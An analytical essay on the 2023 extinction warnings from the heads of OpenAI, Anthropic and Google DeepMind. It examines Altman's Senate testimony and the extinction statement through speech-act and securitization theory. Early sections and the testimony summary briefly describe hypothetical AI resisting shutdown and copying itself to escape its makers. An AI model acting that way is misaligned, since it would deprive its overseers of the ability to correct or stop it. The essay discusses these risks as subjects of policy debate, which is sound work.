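# AI Company Leaders' Warnings of Human Extinction in 2023 and How They Were Judged

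## What is a securitizing move, and who made one about AI in 2023?

In 2023 the heads of three leading artificial intelligence companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said publicly that the technology they were building might cause human extinction. Manufacturers who admit that a product is dangerous usually do so under pressure from a court or a regulator, but these three gave their warnings voluntarily and continued to release new versions. Listeners disagreed about whether the warnings were an honest alarm, an advertisement, or an early attempt to shape the rules.

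### The companies and the danger

All three men ran frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Altman had helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. By early 2023 it had a for-profit arm, Microsoft as its main backer, and more than 100 million ChatGPT users. Amodei had led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021, and Google was among Anthropic's investors. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. The companies competed hard. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its assistant, Claude, on the same day, 14 March 2023.

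"Extinction risk from AI" covers two different fears, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that people build systems more capable than themselves and then cannot correct or stop them. The usual argument is that a system trained to pursue a goal may end up with a slightly different goal from the one its makers intended. Whatever the goal is, the system will do worse at it if someone switches it off, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent that. If it also plans better than its makers, it may succeed. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the claim that such a system would have a reason to prevent shutdown, arguing that machines will have no desire to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in.

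Misuse scenarios don't depend on that argument. In these, people with harmful aims control the system and use it to do something they could not have done alone. The standard example is a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen that is both highly contagious and lethal. The distinction matters when judging the warnings because the threat here is a customer or a thief, rather than the company's product itself, as in the loss-of-control scenario.

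Extinction is also narrower than "existential risk", a phrase often used in its place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk to include the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction, so a world stuck forever under one tyranny would count.

The main public events of 2023 were these:

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems.
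- 16 May: Altman testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published its one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk", the extinction statement for short. All three chiefs signed it.
- 25 July: Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee.
- Autumn: Hassabis and Amodei gave interviews on the danger in the weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November.

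### What a speaker does by warning

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use sentences to act as well as to describe, and the American philosopher John Searle later turned the idea into a system. Austin distinguished between saying a meaningful sentence (the locution), what the speaker does in saying it, such as ordering, promising or warning (the illocution), and what the speaker brings about by saying it (the perlocution). If a warning frightens a hearer into running away, that effect is part of the perlocution. "Speech act" usually means the illocution. A rough test for an illocution is whether a speaker can perform it by announcing it. Warning passes because a speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you", while convincing is a perlocution because saying "I convince you" does not convince anyone.

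A sentence's words often don't settle what the speaker is doing by saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985) writes the structure as F(P), where P is the content of the utterance and F is its force, which can vary even when P stays the same. So when a chief executive says that AI might kill everyone, the content is clear but the force is not. The statement could be a forecast, a warning, a request that governments step in, or a disclaimer made early in case things go badly.

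Searle and Vanderveken point out that someone who warns of a danger is committed to the claim that it exists. A chief executive who has warned of extinction therefore cannot later dismiss the danger as fantasy without retracting that claim. Speakers can retract claims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a retraction is a further act, and listeners can ask for the reasons.

The sincerity condition is that the speaker should hold the belief or intention that the act expresses. Someone who makes a promise should intend to keep it, and someone who gives a warning should believe that what they warn of would be bad for the hearer. Austin called a breach of this condition an "abuse" of the procedure. The act is still performed, so if I promise to meet you for lunch with no intention of turning up, I have still promised. He distinguished this from a "misfire", in which the act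 is not performed at all, as when a passer-by with no authority tries to name a ship.

An insincere warning is still a warning, and it can also be true. If a shopkeeper shouts "Fire!" only to clear the shop at closing time, he has warned the customers insincerely, but the warning is true if the back room happens to be burning. Whether a speaker believes a warning, whether it is correct and whether anyone acts on it are separate questions. Much of the argument about the three company leaders confused these questions, most often by concluding that a warning was false because the speaker had a motive to give it.

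### From speech acts to securitization

Scholars of security long asked which threats were real and how large they were. In the late 1980s the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver proposed asking what someone does by calling a thing a matter of security. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that a state representative who does this claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger. The statement is itself a political act, and analysts can study it without first settling how dangerous the thing is. Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School.

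In securitization theory, an issue is securitized when it is accepted as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. The *securitizing actor* makes the claim. The *referent object* is what the actor says must survive, traditionally a state, but it may be a nation, a species or humanity. The *audience* is whoever must agree. The *exceptional measures* are steps outside normal politics, such as suspending a right, starting a war or spending without the usual scrutiny. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) adds the "referent subject", which is the source of the threat. E-International Relations' introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, uses three questions to similar effect: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

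A *securitizing move* is an attempt to get others to see an issue as a threat to survival. The audience then decides whether to accept that view, as Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*. By this definition, quite a few people made such a move about AI in 2023, including the organisers of the pause letter and of the extinction statement, and the three company chiefs when they signed the statement. That does not settle how well their words meet the theory's fuller tests.

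Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three conditions that help a move to succeed. The speaker should follow the grammar of security by presenting the issue as an urgent matter of survival that takes priority over everything else. The speaker should also have standing with the audience, as a general does on invasion or an epidemiologist on plague. Finally, the alleged threat should have features that make the claim easy to believe. Tanks massing at a border, for example, are more convincing than a column of statistics. These conditions affect how likely a move is to succeed, whereas Austin's conditions must be met for a speech act to be performed at all. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, argues with some justification that the literature has confused the two.

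The audience is the weakest part of the scheme. In the 1998 book, a claim only has to resonate enough to make emergency steps possible, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that nobody has said how to measure resonance. There is also usually more than one audience. They cite the political scientist Mark Salter, who distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. A claim that persuades a committee of legislators may fail to persuade a conference of engineers.

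### A case from start to finish: Britain and Iraq

The British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates the parts of a securitizing move. The securitizing actor was the prime minister, Tony Blair. In September 2002 his government published a dossier on Iraq's supposed chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, with a foreword in which Blair wrote that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. The referent subject was Saddam Hussein's regime and its weapons. The referent object was Britain and, more loosely, world peace. The exceptional measure was going to war without a new United Nations Security Council resolution.

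Blair's move had the right grammar, since he presented the danger as grave, growing and made worse by delay. He also had standing, because a prime minister sees secret intelligence that his listeners do not. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s made the threat easier to believe. Even so, his audiences split. About a million people marched against the war in London on 15 February 2003, but on 18 March the House of Commons approved military action by 412 votes to 149. The invasion began two days later. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, drawing on the political scientist Paul Roe, distinguish an audience's moral support from its formal support. Blair failed to win moral support from the public, but he won formal support from Parliament, which was the kind he needed in order to act.

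The weapons did not exist. Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about them with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. People still dispute how far Blair believed his own case. The securitization nonetheless succeeded in March 2003, regardless of whether the weapons existed or Blair believed they did. But it made it harder for David Cameron to win the Commons' support for military action in Syria in August 2013, after a chemical attack that had actually taken place. He conceded in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost by 285 votes to 272.

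### Where does the act take place?

Scholars of securitization disagree about which part of such a story matters most. Vuori describes two camps, which the literature calls philosophical and sociological.

The philosophical reading, which Vuori defends, focuses on the illocution. To declare something a matter of security is to try to change people's rights and duties, such as what the government may do and what citizens must accept. A successful move changes these directly, but even a failed one changes the situation, because the speaker has taken on a commitment and later speakers have to reckon with what was said. Drawing on the Italian philosopher Marina Sbisà, Vuori also observes that hearers assume a speaker is sincere unless they have some reason for doubt, and that once they have caught a speaker being insincere, they may presume insincerity from then on. Cameron's defeat fits this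 rather well, although it was someone else's speech that had made his hearers distrustful.

On the sociological reading, whose best-known advocate is Thierry Balzacq, the words do little by themselves. Their effect depends on how the audience is already disposed, how much power the speaker and listener each have, and what has happened recently. Scholars influenced by this approach study databases, laws and border procedures as well as speeches, and some of the measures they find are unexceptional. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Tugba Basaran's work on the waiting zones that states set up inside airports, where states used ordinary legislation to do what one might have expected to require emergency powers.

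Each camp has a fair objection to the other. Balzacq objects that a theory built on the speech act leaves the audience with nothing to do. Wæver replies, according to Vuori, that if context explains everything, then nobody is responsible for anything and the analyst ends up having to describe all of society. Stritzel, who sides with the sociologists, traces the problem to the 1998 book itself, where a single page describes securitization both as a process of building a shared understanding and as "the utterance itself".

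This disagreement affects what counts as evidence. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, holds that a securitization exists only when somebody changes their behaviour and cites the threat as the reason. Vuori denies that changed behaviour can be the test of success or failure. Applying Floyd's criterion to 2023 means examining budgets, laws and company decisions, while applying Vuori's means starting with the transcripts. Readers can use both approaches. A transcript is enough to show that a chief executive gave a warning and what it committed him to, but showing that anyone believed him requires evidence from votes, polls and conduct.

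### When the speaker makes the danger

Neither camp had a case like this one in mind. Wæver's original speaker is a state official, and in his essay he describes security as something elites articulate "in an institutional voice". He wrote that those who run the state can easily use the word "security" for self-serving ends. His leading example was the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which could treat almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the system's survival. The theory has therefore allowed for self-interested speakers from the beginning, but the danger they name comes from someone else, such as a foreign army, a dissident or a migrant.

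Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde later allowed lobbyists and pressure groups to be securitizing actors. Their book treats businesses as "functional actors", which strongly affect a field but are neither the thing under threat nor the one calling for its protection. Their example is a polluting company. They assumed the polluter would not raise the alarm itself, which was a safe assumption for most of industrial history.

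The classic theory also doesn't help much with motive, because its founders deliberately left out speakers' intentions. Floyd tries to account for them by asking who benefits. If the measures taken match the alarm, she infers that the speaker meant to protect the referent object. If they don't match, and the speaker gains funding or a reason to exist, she calls the securitization "agent benefiting". Her example is the Clinton administration, which described environmental decline as a threat to American security but, by her account, did little to treat it as one. The inference is useful but can be wrong, since a government may be sincere but fail to get funding from Congress. Floyd's self-interested speaker profits from the alarm, while an AI company may also profit from the technology it warns about.

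Even the word "warning" doesn't quite fit here. Linguists commonly distinguish warnings from threats by who will cause the harm. The speaker will cause it if he is making a threat, but not if he is warning someone about ice on a step. A chief executive who says that his industry's next products might kill people is describing harm that would result partly from his own decisions, though he does not want it and is not using it to extort anything. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could each have cancelled a training run, whereas Blair could not have disarmed Iraq by changing his own plans. But one company's restraint would not have removed the danger while the other two continued their work.

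## What did Sam Altman tell the Senate in May 2023?

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement he signed. He told the senators that AI could do "significant harm to the world" and asked them to create an agency to license the most powerful models. He did not tell them that AI might cause human extinction, even when the chairman quoted Altman's earlier words on the subject.

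Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing, which lasted almost three hours. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Three witnesses testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who had long criticised the methods behind systems such as ChatGPT. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), nobody uses the words "extinction" or "existential".

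### The prepared statements

Hawley opened by asking whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge, or the atomic bomb. Altman later said, "We think it can be a printing press moment," and added that everyone would have to work together to make it so. He told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", but that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models".

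His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), is longer and just as measured. Altman described a virtual tutor for schoolchildren and a landscaper with dyslexia who won a $260,000 contract with help from an AI tool that improved his emails. The dangers he discussed at any length were privacy, children's safety, inaccuracy, disinformation, cyber attacks and job losses. He mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly. He wrote that OpenAI was developing tests for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security", and that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested how far GPT-4 could act on its own. A footnote cites *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay in which OpenAI said it would act as if the risks were existential, but the statement itself does not include that stronger warning.

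Altman asked for licensing or registration of models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", a process for keeping safety standards up to date, and international cooperation. He also called it vital that AI companies test their models inside and outside the company before release and publish the results. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted that sentence back to him in a 2024 letter, which also cited the extinction statement.

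### The quotation from 2015

Blumenthal asked the first questions. He noted that Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Blumenthal said job losses were his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's was, and whether Altman shared the concern.

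The suggestion that Altman meant employment was wrong. The line opens his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which he wrote some months before OpenAI was founded and in which he never mentions employment. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive than superhuman AI but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine could wipe people out without being hostile, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. This is a blunt statement of the loss-of-control argument.

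At the hearing, Altman did not correct the misreading and talked about jobs. He said he expected a significant effect on employment, though nobody could predict it exactly, and believed that future jobs would be better. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He had used both phrases the evening before, at a dinner with more than 60 members of the House of Representatives. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, told CNN that Altman's "most helpful contribution was ramping down the hype". Altman had therefore probably prepared his answer before the hearing rather than improvised it to evade the question.

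After giving his own answer about jobs, Marcus said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said that OpenAI had tried to be "very clear about the magnitude of the risks", and that his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

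Altman named his own industry as the source of the danger, which people who warn of security threats rarely do. But he said much less than he had in his 2015 blog post, which he did not retract. "Significant harm to the world" could mean extinction or a bad decade for the labour market. If a warning commits the speaker to the existence of the danger, as Searle and Vanderveken hold, then Altman committed himself under oath to a danger without specifying its size. A listener who had read the blog post could infer that he meant extinction, but Blumenthal had quoted from it and still thought that it might be about jobs.

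### Why would a company ask for a regulator?

Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, seemed more struck by the request than by the danger. He could not recall companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he paraphrased their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He asked Montgomery to explain the change. She answered that IBM depended on public trust and had for years favoured "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

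Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that building a nuclear power plant in the United States requires a licence, and asked Altman whether AI tools should require one too. Altman said yes, and that he would be "enthusiastic" about a new agency to issue the licences. He also agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a licence and so put a company out of business. Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary, which baffled Graham.

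Graham then asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman said that OpenAI had been clear about the upsides of the technology and "also been clear about what the downsides are", and that this was why an agency was needed. He did not say what the downsides were. Graham then gave the example of ladders, which have to meet safety standards and whose makers a customer can sue. "That's why we're agreeing with you," said Altman. Within a couple of minutes he had accepted comparisons with both a nuclear reactor and a ladder, and the case he made to Graham for an agency did not depend on which comparison was closer.

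Graham used his last minute of questioning to ask whether AI could let an armed drone choose its own target. Altman said he thought "we shouldn't allow that". When asked whether it could be done, he said "Sure." This short exchange was the hearing's only one about a machine that kills people, and later that week a TechCrunch interviewer mistakenly told Marcus that weapons had not come up.

### Kennedy's third hypothesis

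John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking about extinction. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, on purpose or by accident, use the technology to "kill all of us". He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day".

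Altman proposed three:

- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence.
- Models would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before release. One such test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its makers' computers.
- Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit the results.

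Altman tied the second proposal to Kennedy's third hypothesis. The makers of a model that can copy itself onto other machines may be unable to switch it off, so the test makes most sense to someone who takes loss of control seriously. Later in the hearing Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to say which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing rules. Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to "help create novel biological agents", which is the standard misuse scenario. His proposed tests therefore covered both loss of control and misuse, but he never explained to the senators how either might lead to a disaster.

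Kennedy asked for the details in writing. Altman's written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), included the GPT-4 "system card", OpenAI's published account of the model's risks. Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman replied that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets and at other times used "more holistic and qualitative criteria", such as whether its understanding of the risks had become reasonably stable. He had asked Congress to require pass-or-fail tests that OpenAI itself had not yet settled on. This was understandable, since researchers had only recently begun to design such tests, but it left legislators with little to put in a bill.

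Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new system. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. On WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus wondered whether it was still regulatory capture if the senators "just hand you the keys to the regulations". Regulatory capture happens when firms shape rules or regulators to serve their own interests.

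The last part of this exchange became the best known. Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." He added that he was doing the job "because I love it", and Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer. Altman did not mention that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through the investment firm Y Combinator. The impression that he had nothing to gain probably helped him with the committee. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later called him "a bit of a unicorn" and invited him to explain why OpenAI had started as a non-profit.

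### Licences for machines that did not yet exist

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not imagine how a licensing scheme would cope with anything as varied as AI, and that nobody needed a licence just to label computer-generated pictures. Altman agreed that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as AI approached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. That might take a long time, he said, but the world should treat it as seriously as "other very powerful technologies". In his written answers, he again reserved licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, and compared it with the licences governments require in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

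Altman's reply to Hirono explains how he could say that the benefits of OpenAI's tools far outweighed the risks and still ask for a regulator. He wanted the regulator for different systems, so the licence he was requesting would not have applied to anything OpenAI was then selling.

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release, and Altman answered by explaining why the company released models at all. He said people and institutions needed time to understand the technology, find its limits and work out the rules, and that building a very powerful system in secret and dropping it "on the world all at once" would not go well. This is a good argument about dangers that emerge gradually, such as disinformation, because people can learn from each release before the stakes rise. It is weaker for a model that could do irreparable damage the first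 time it escaped control, because nobody would have a chance to apply what they had learned.

### Capture, lawsuits and a pause

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had come to support the idea of an agency, asked what could go wrong with it. Altman named two risks. Rules might slow American companies down so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and they might impose costs that OpenAI could bear but a start-up could not. He said the pressure should be "on us" and on Google. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but "we just keep out the little players". Altman had already warned against one of the main effects of capture, though he had not used the term.

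Hawley took up the point towards the end of the hearing, saying that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed that Congress instead give anyone harmed by AI the right to go to court: "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?", though he agreed that clearer laws would be a good thing. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take ten years or more. Nobody raised the simpler objection that after human extinction there would be no one left to sue or be compensated. The threat of damages may well discourage a company from giving out bad medical advice, and Hawley's proposal suited the harms he had in mind, but those did not include extinction.

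He also asked about the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, though he said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Altman rejected the idea, saying he preferred audits and safety standards to "a calendar-clock pause", and asked what would happen when the six months ran out. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "we don't have plans to do it in the next 6 months", which stated an intention but did not promise anything. In November, just under six months later, Altman told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

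Altman then made what was arguably the gravest statement in his testimony. He expected that there would be times "when we find something that we don't understand" and really would need to pause. When Hawley asked what he meant, Altman said OpenAI saw nothing yet that would make it afraid of creating "something dangerous even in that process", meaning during training, before anyone outside the company had used the model. He added, "But that may happen." Bad medical advice and fake election notices do harm only after a product reaches the public, but Altman was saying that OpenAI, the leading company, might one day build a model that was dangerous while still in training. Hawley then asked Montgomery for IBM's view of the pause.

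The senators who spoke about a pause after that opposed it or thought it impossible. Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would not stop, and Booker said that "nobody's pausing". A halt to training was the closest thing to an exceptional measure that anyone discussed that day, and no senator supported it.

### What the senators heard

Thirteen senators questioned the witnesses. The table lists their main subjects.

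| Senator | Main subjects of the questions |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Labels for accuracy, job losses, privacy |
| Hawley | Manipulation of voters, the contest for users' attention, lawsuits |
| Durbin | Legal immunity for technology companies, international rules |
| Blackburn | Songwriters' copyright, privacy |
| Klobuchar | False election information, payment for local news |
| Graham | Lawsuits, licensing, armed drones |
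| Coons | How to give models values, elections, Chinese influence |
| Kennedy | Rules for a world in which AI could kill everyone |
| Hirono | Harmful content, how licensing would work |
| Padilla | Bias, languages other than English |
| Ossoff | What the law should cover, police use of predictions, privacy, children |
| Booker | The power of a few large companies |
| Welch | The risks of creating an agency |

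Much of this followed from the senators' experience with social media. Durbin, Coons, Graham and others regretted that Congress had let online platforms grow without rules, and they kept returning to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to do better. Legislators naturally compare a technology that may do great harm with the last one that did. The comparison made AI look like a problem that allows second chances, because Congress could still investigate the damage from social media years afterwards.

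Near the end, Hawley read out his list of dangers: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and the "degradation of free elections in America". He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and moved on to his next question without waiting for an answer. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023) issued a press release that day covering elections, privacy and lawsuits. It correctly quoted Altman as saying that one of these was among his areas "of greatest concern"; he was talking about the use of AI to manipulate voters.

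Oremus, by contrast, said on the WNYC Studios programme that the thinking at the hearing was mostly speculative and far-off, concerned with an AI that goes rogue and kills everyone. He had a point about the remedies, because Altman designed his licensing scheme for future systems. But the senators' questions and the witnesses' remarks don't support his description. Marcus said in the second round that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said soon afterwards that they had spent most of the day on current risks, which he thought appropriate, but that the senators should also make time for more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away.

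Blumenthal's reply suggests that Altman had been franker in private. The chairman said that, having talked to Altman privately, he agreed that the greater danger "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". What Altman told him is not on the record. Altman's softer public testimony was well received. Axios (2023) noted that both parties usually question technology executives harshly, while the senators welcomed Altman, "at least for now". Fung (2023), in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, wrote that Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress".

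### Marcus changes his mind

Right after that exchange with Blumenthal, Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, asked to add something for the record. He said Altman's sincerity about those fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television did not convey, and Altman thanked him.

The remark carried weight because Marcus was a critic of OpenAI and the other big technology companies. In his opening statement he had summed up the companies' plan as "Trust us", and he had said that OpenAI was now "largely beholden to Microsoft". He also told TechCrunch that the AI of the day threatened democracy but was "not going to annihilate all humans". Still, Marcus was relying on Altman's manner at close range, which is a poor guide to what someone believes, and Altman had barely described the fears that Marcus was vouching for.

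Marcus later lost confidence in Altman. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors pressed for his return, and Marcus thought it a bad sign that they could overpower the board so easily (Fortune, 2023). In September 2024, Fortune ran an extract from Marcus's new book under the headline *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024). On the hearing's second anniversary, Marcus withdrew his testimonial in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), writing, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He now considered Altman "phenomenal at reading the room" and at telling people what they wanted to hear.

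Marcus gave several reasons. Altman had not told Kennedy about his indirect stake in OpenAI or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. While he was asking Congress for regulation, his company was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act. And when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he "sang an entirely different tune", in Marcus's words. At that hearing, Altman stressed that regulation must not slow America down in its race with China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*).

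These reasons count against Altman's candour about money and the sincerity of his request for regulation. When a company lobbies against one set of rules while its chief executive calls for another, people may suspect that he does not want the rules he asks for. Altman's position changed less than Marcus suggests, since Altman had already warned Welch in 2023 about losing ground to China. In 2025 he put that worry first and dropped the licensing proposal.

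None of this shows that Altman did not believe in the danger. Marcus vouched for the sincerity of Altman's fears in 2023. When he withdrew his trust in Altman in 2025, he was making a broader judgement based on different evidence. His change of mind fits fairly well with Vuori's observation that listeners who catch a speaker being insincere may presume insincerity from then on. Yet even in the essay in which he withdrew his trust, Marcus gave two reasons why the American government should stop placing so much faith in Altman: Altman's track record and his sworn statement that AI could cause significant harm to the world.

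## Which executives signed the extinction statement, and which did not?

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence about the "risk of extinction from AI". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among more than 350 people who had signed it by that day, although Altman had avoided the word "extinction" at the Senate hearing two weeks earlier. The heads of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple had not signed, and neither had Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI for most of a decade.

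### What a signature committed anyone to

The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

The statement is worded as a recommendation. It presupposes that AI could cause extinction but doesn't assert it or give a probability, so a signer could think the chance was one in a thousand or one in two. "Mitigating" means reducing a risk, not removing it. "A global priority" leaves open how high the priority should be and who should pay for it. The statement includes no date and no proposed measure.

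The statement also describes the risk as coming "from AI" without mentioning that some of the signatories were building it. At the Senate hearing, Altman had named his own industry as the source of the danger but was vague about how large the danger was. The statement he signed specifies a risk of extinction but doesn't mention the industry.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests the kind of effort the signatories had in mind, because governments already have treaties, agencies and budgets for both. But either could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species, so a reader may think of a catastrophe rather than extinction. At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, read the statement this way. He wrote on his blog within days that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison, and took the statement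 to mean that AI deserved the same serious attention as the other two dangers.

The Center for AI Safety publicised the statement in stronger terms than the statement itself used. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger, while the signatories had agreed only on how much attention it should get. The headline also described the scientists as warning, and most newspapers reported the statement as a warning too. That is a fair reading of what the best-known signatories were doing, but the statement's wording alone does not establish it.

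### How the organisers chose the wording

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that extinction had been a taboo subject in the field for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. He proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it.

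The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* wrote on its web page that they wanted to "open up discussion" and "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers who privately worry about extinction may keep quiet if each thinks he is alone, and a public list of names removes that reason for silence.

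Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He kept it short to unite people who disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies, and said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed.

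A university researcher and a non-profit worded the statement to be easy to agree to. The three executives signed it but did not write it, and no one has reported that they asked for it. This makes it less likely that the companies invented the statement as publicity, though they could still have seen an advantage in signing.

On the day the statement was published, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, offered a less flattering explanation for the executives' willingness to sign. He argued that the lack of detail was no doubt "a big draw" for people like Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it made their technology sound powerful while avoiding any concrete step that might limit their options. This is compatible with Hendrycks's account, since a text without demands attracts both people who disagree about what to demand and people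 who want no demands. But Altman doesn't fit the second group well. He had asked the Senate for licensing, and a week before the statement came out, he and two colleagues had published a proposal for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The names, company by company

The Center divided the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The table uses the same two groups for the executives and co-founders of the main AI companies, with the positions the Center gives.

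| Company | "AI Scientists" | "Other Notable Figures" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever (co-founder and chief scientist), John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founders) | Sam Altman (chief executive), Mira Murati (chief technology officer) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder and chief AGI scientist) | Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown (co-founders) | Daniela Amodei (president) |
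| Google | James Manyika (senior vice-president), Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias (vice-presidents) | Marian Croak (vice-president) |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer) |
| Inflection AI | | Mustafa Suleyman (chief executive) |
| Stability AI | | Emad Mostaque (chief executive) |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) | |

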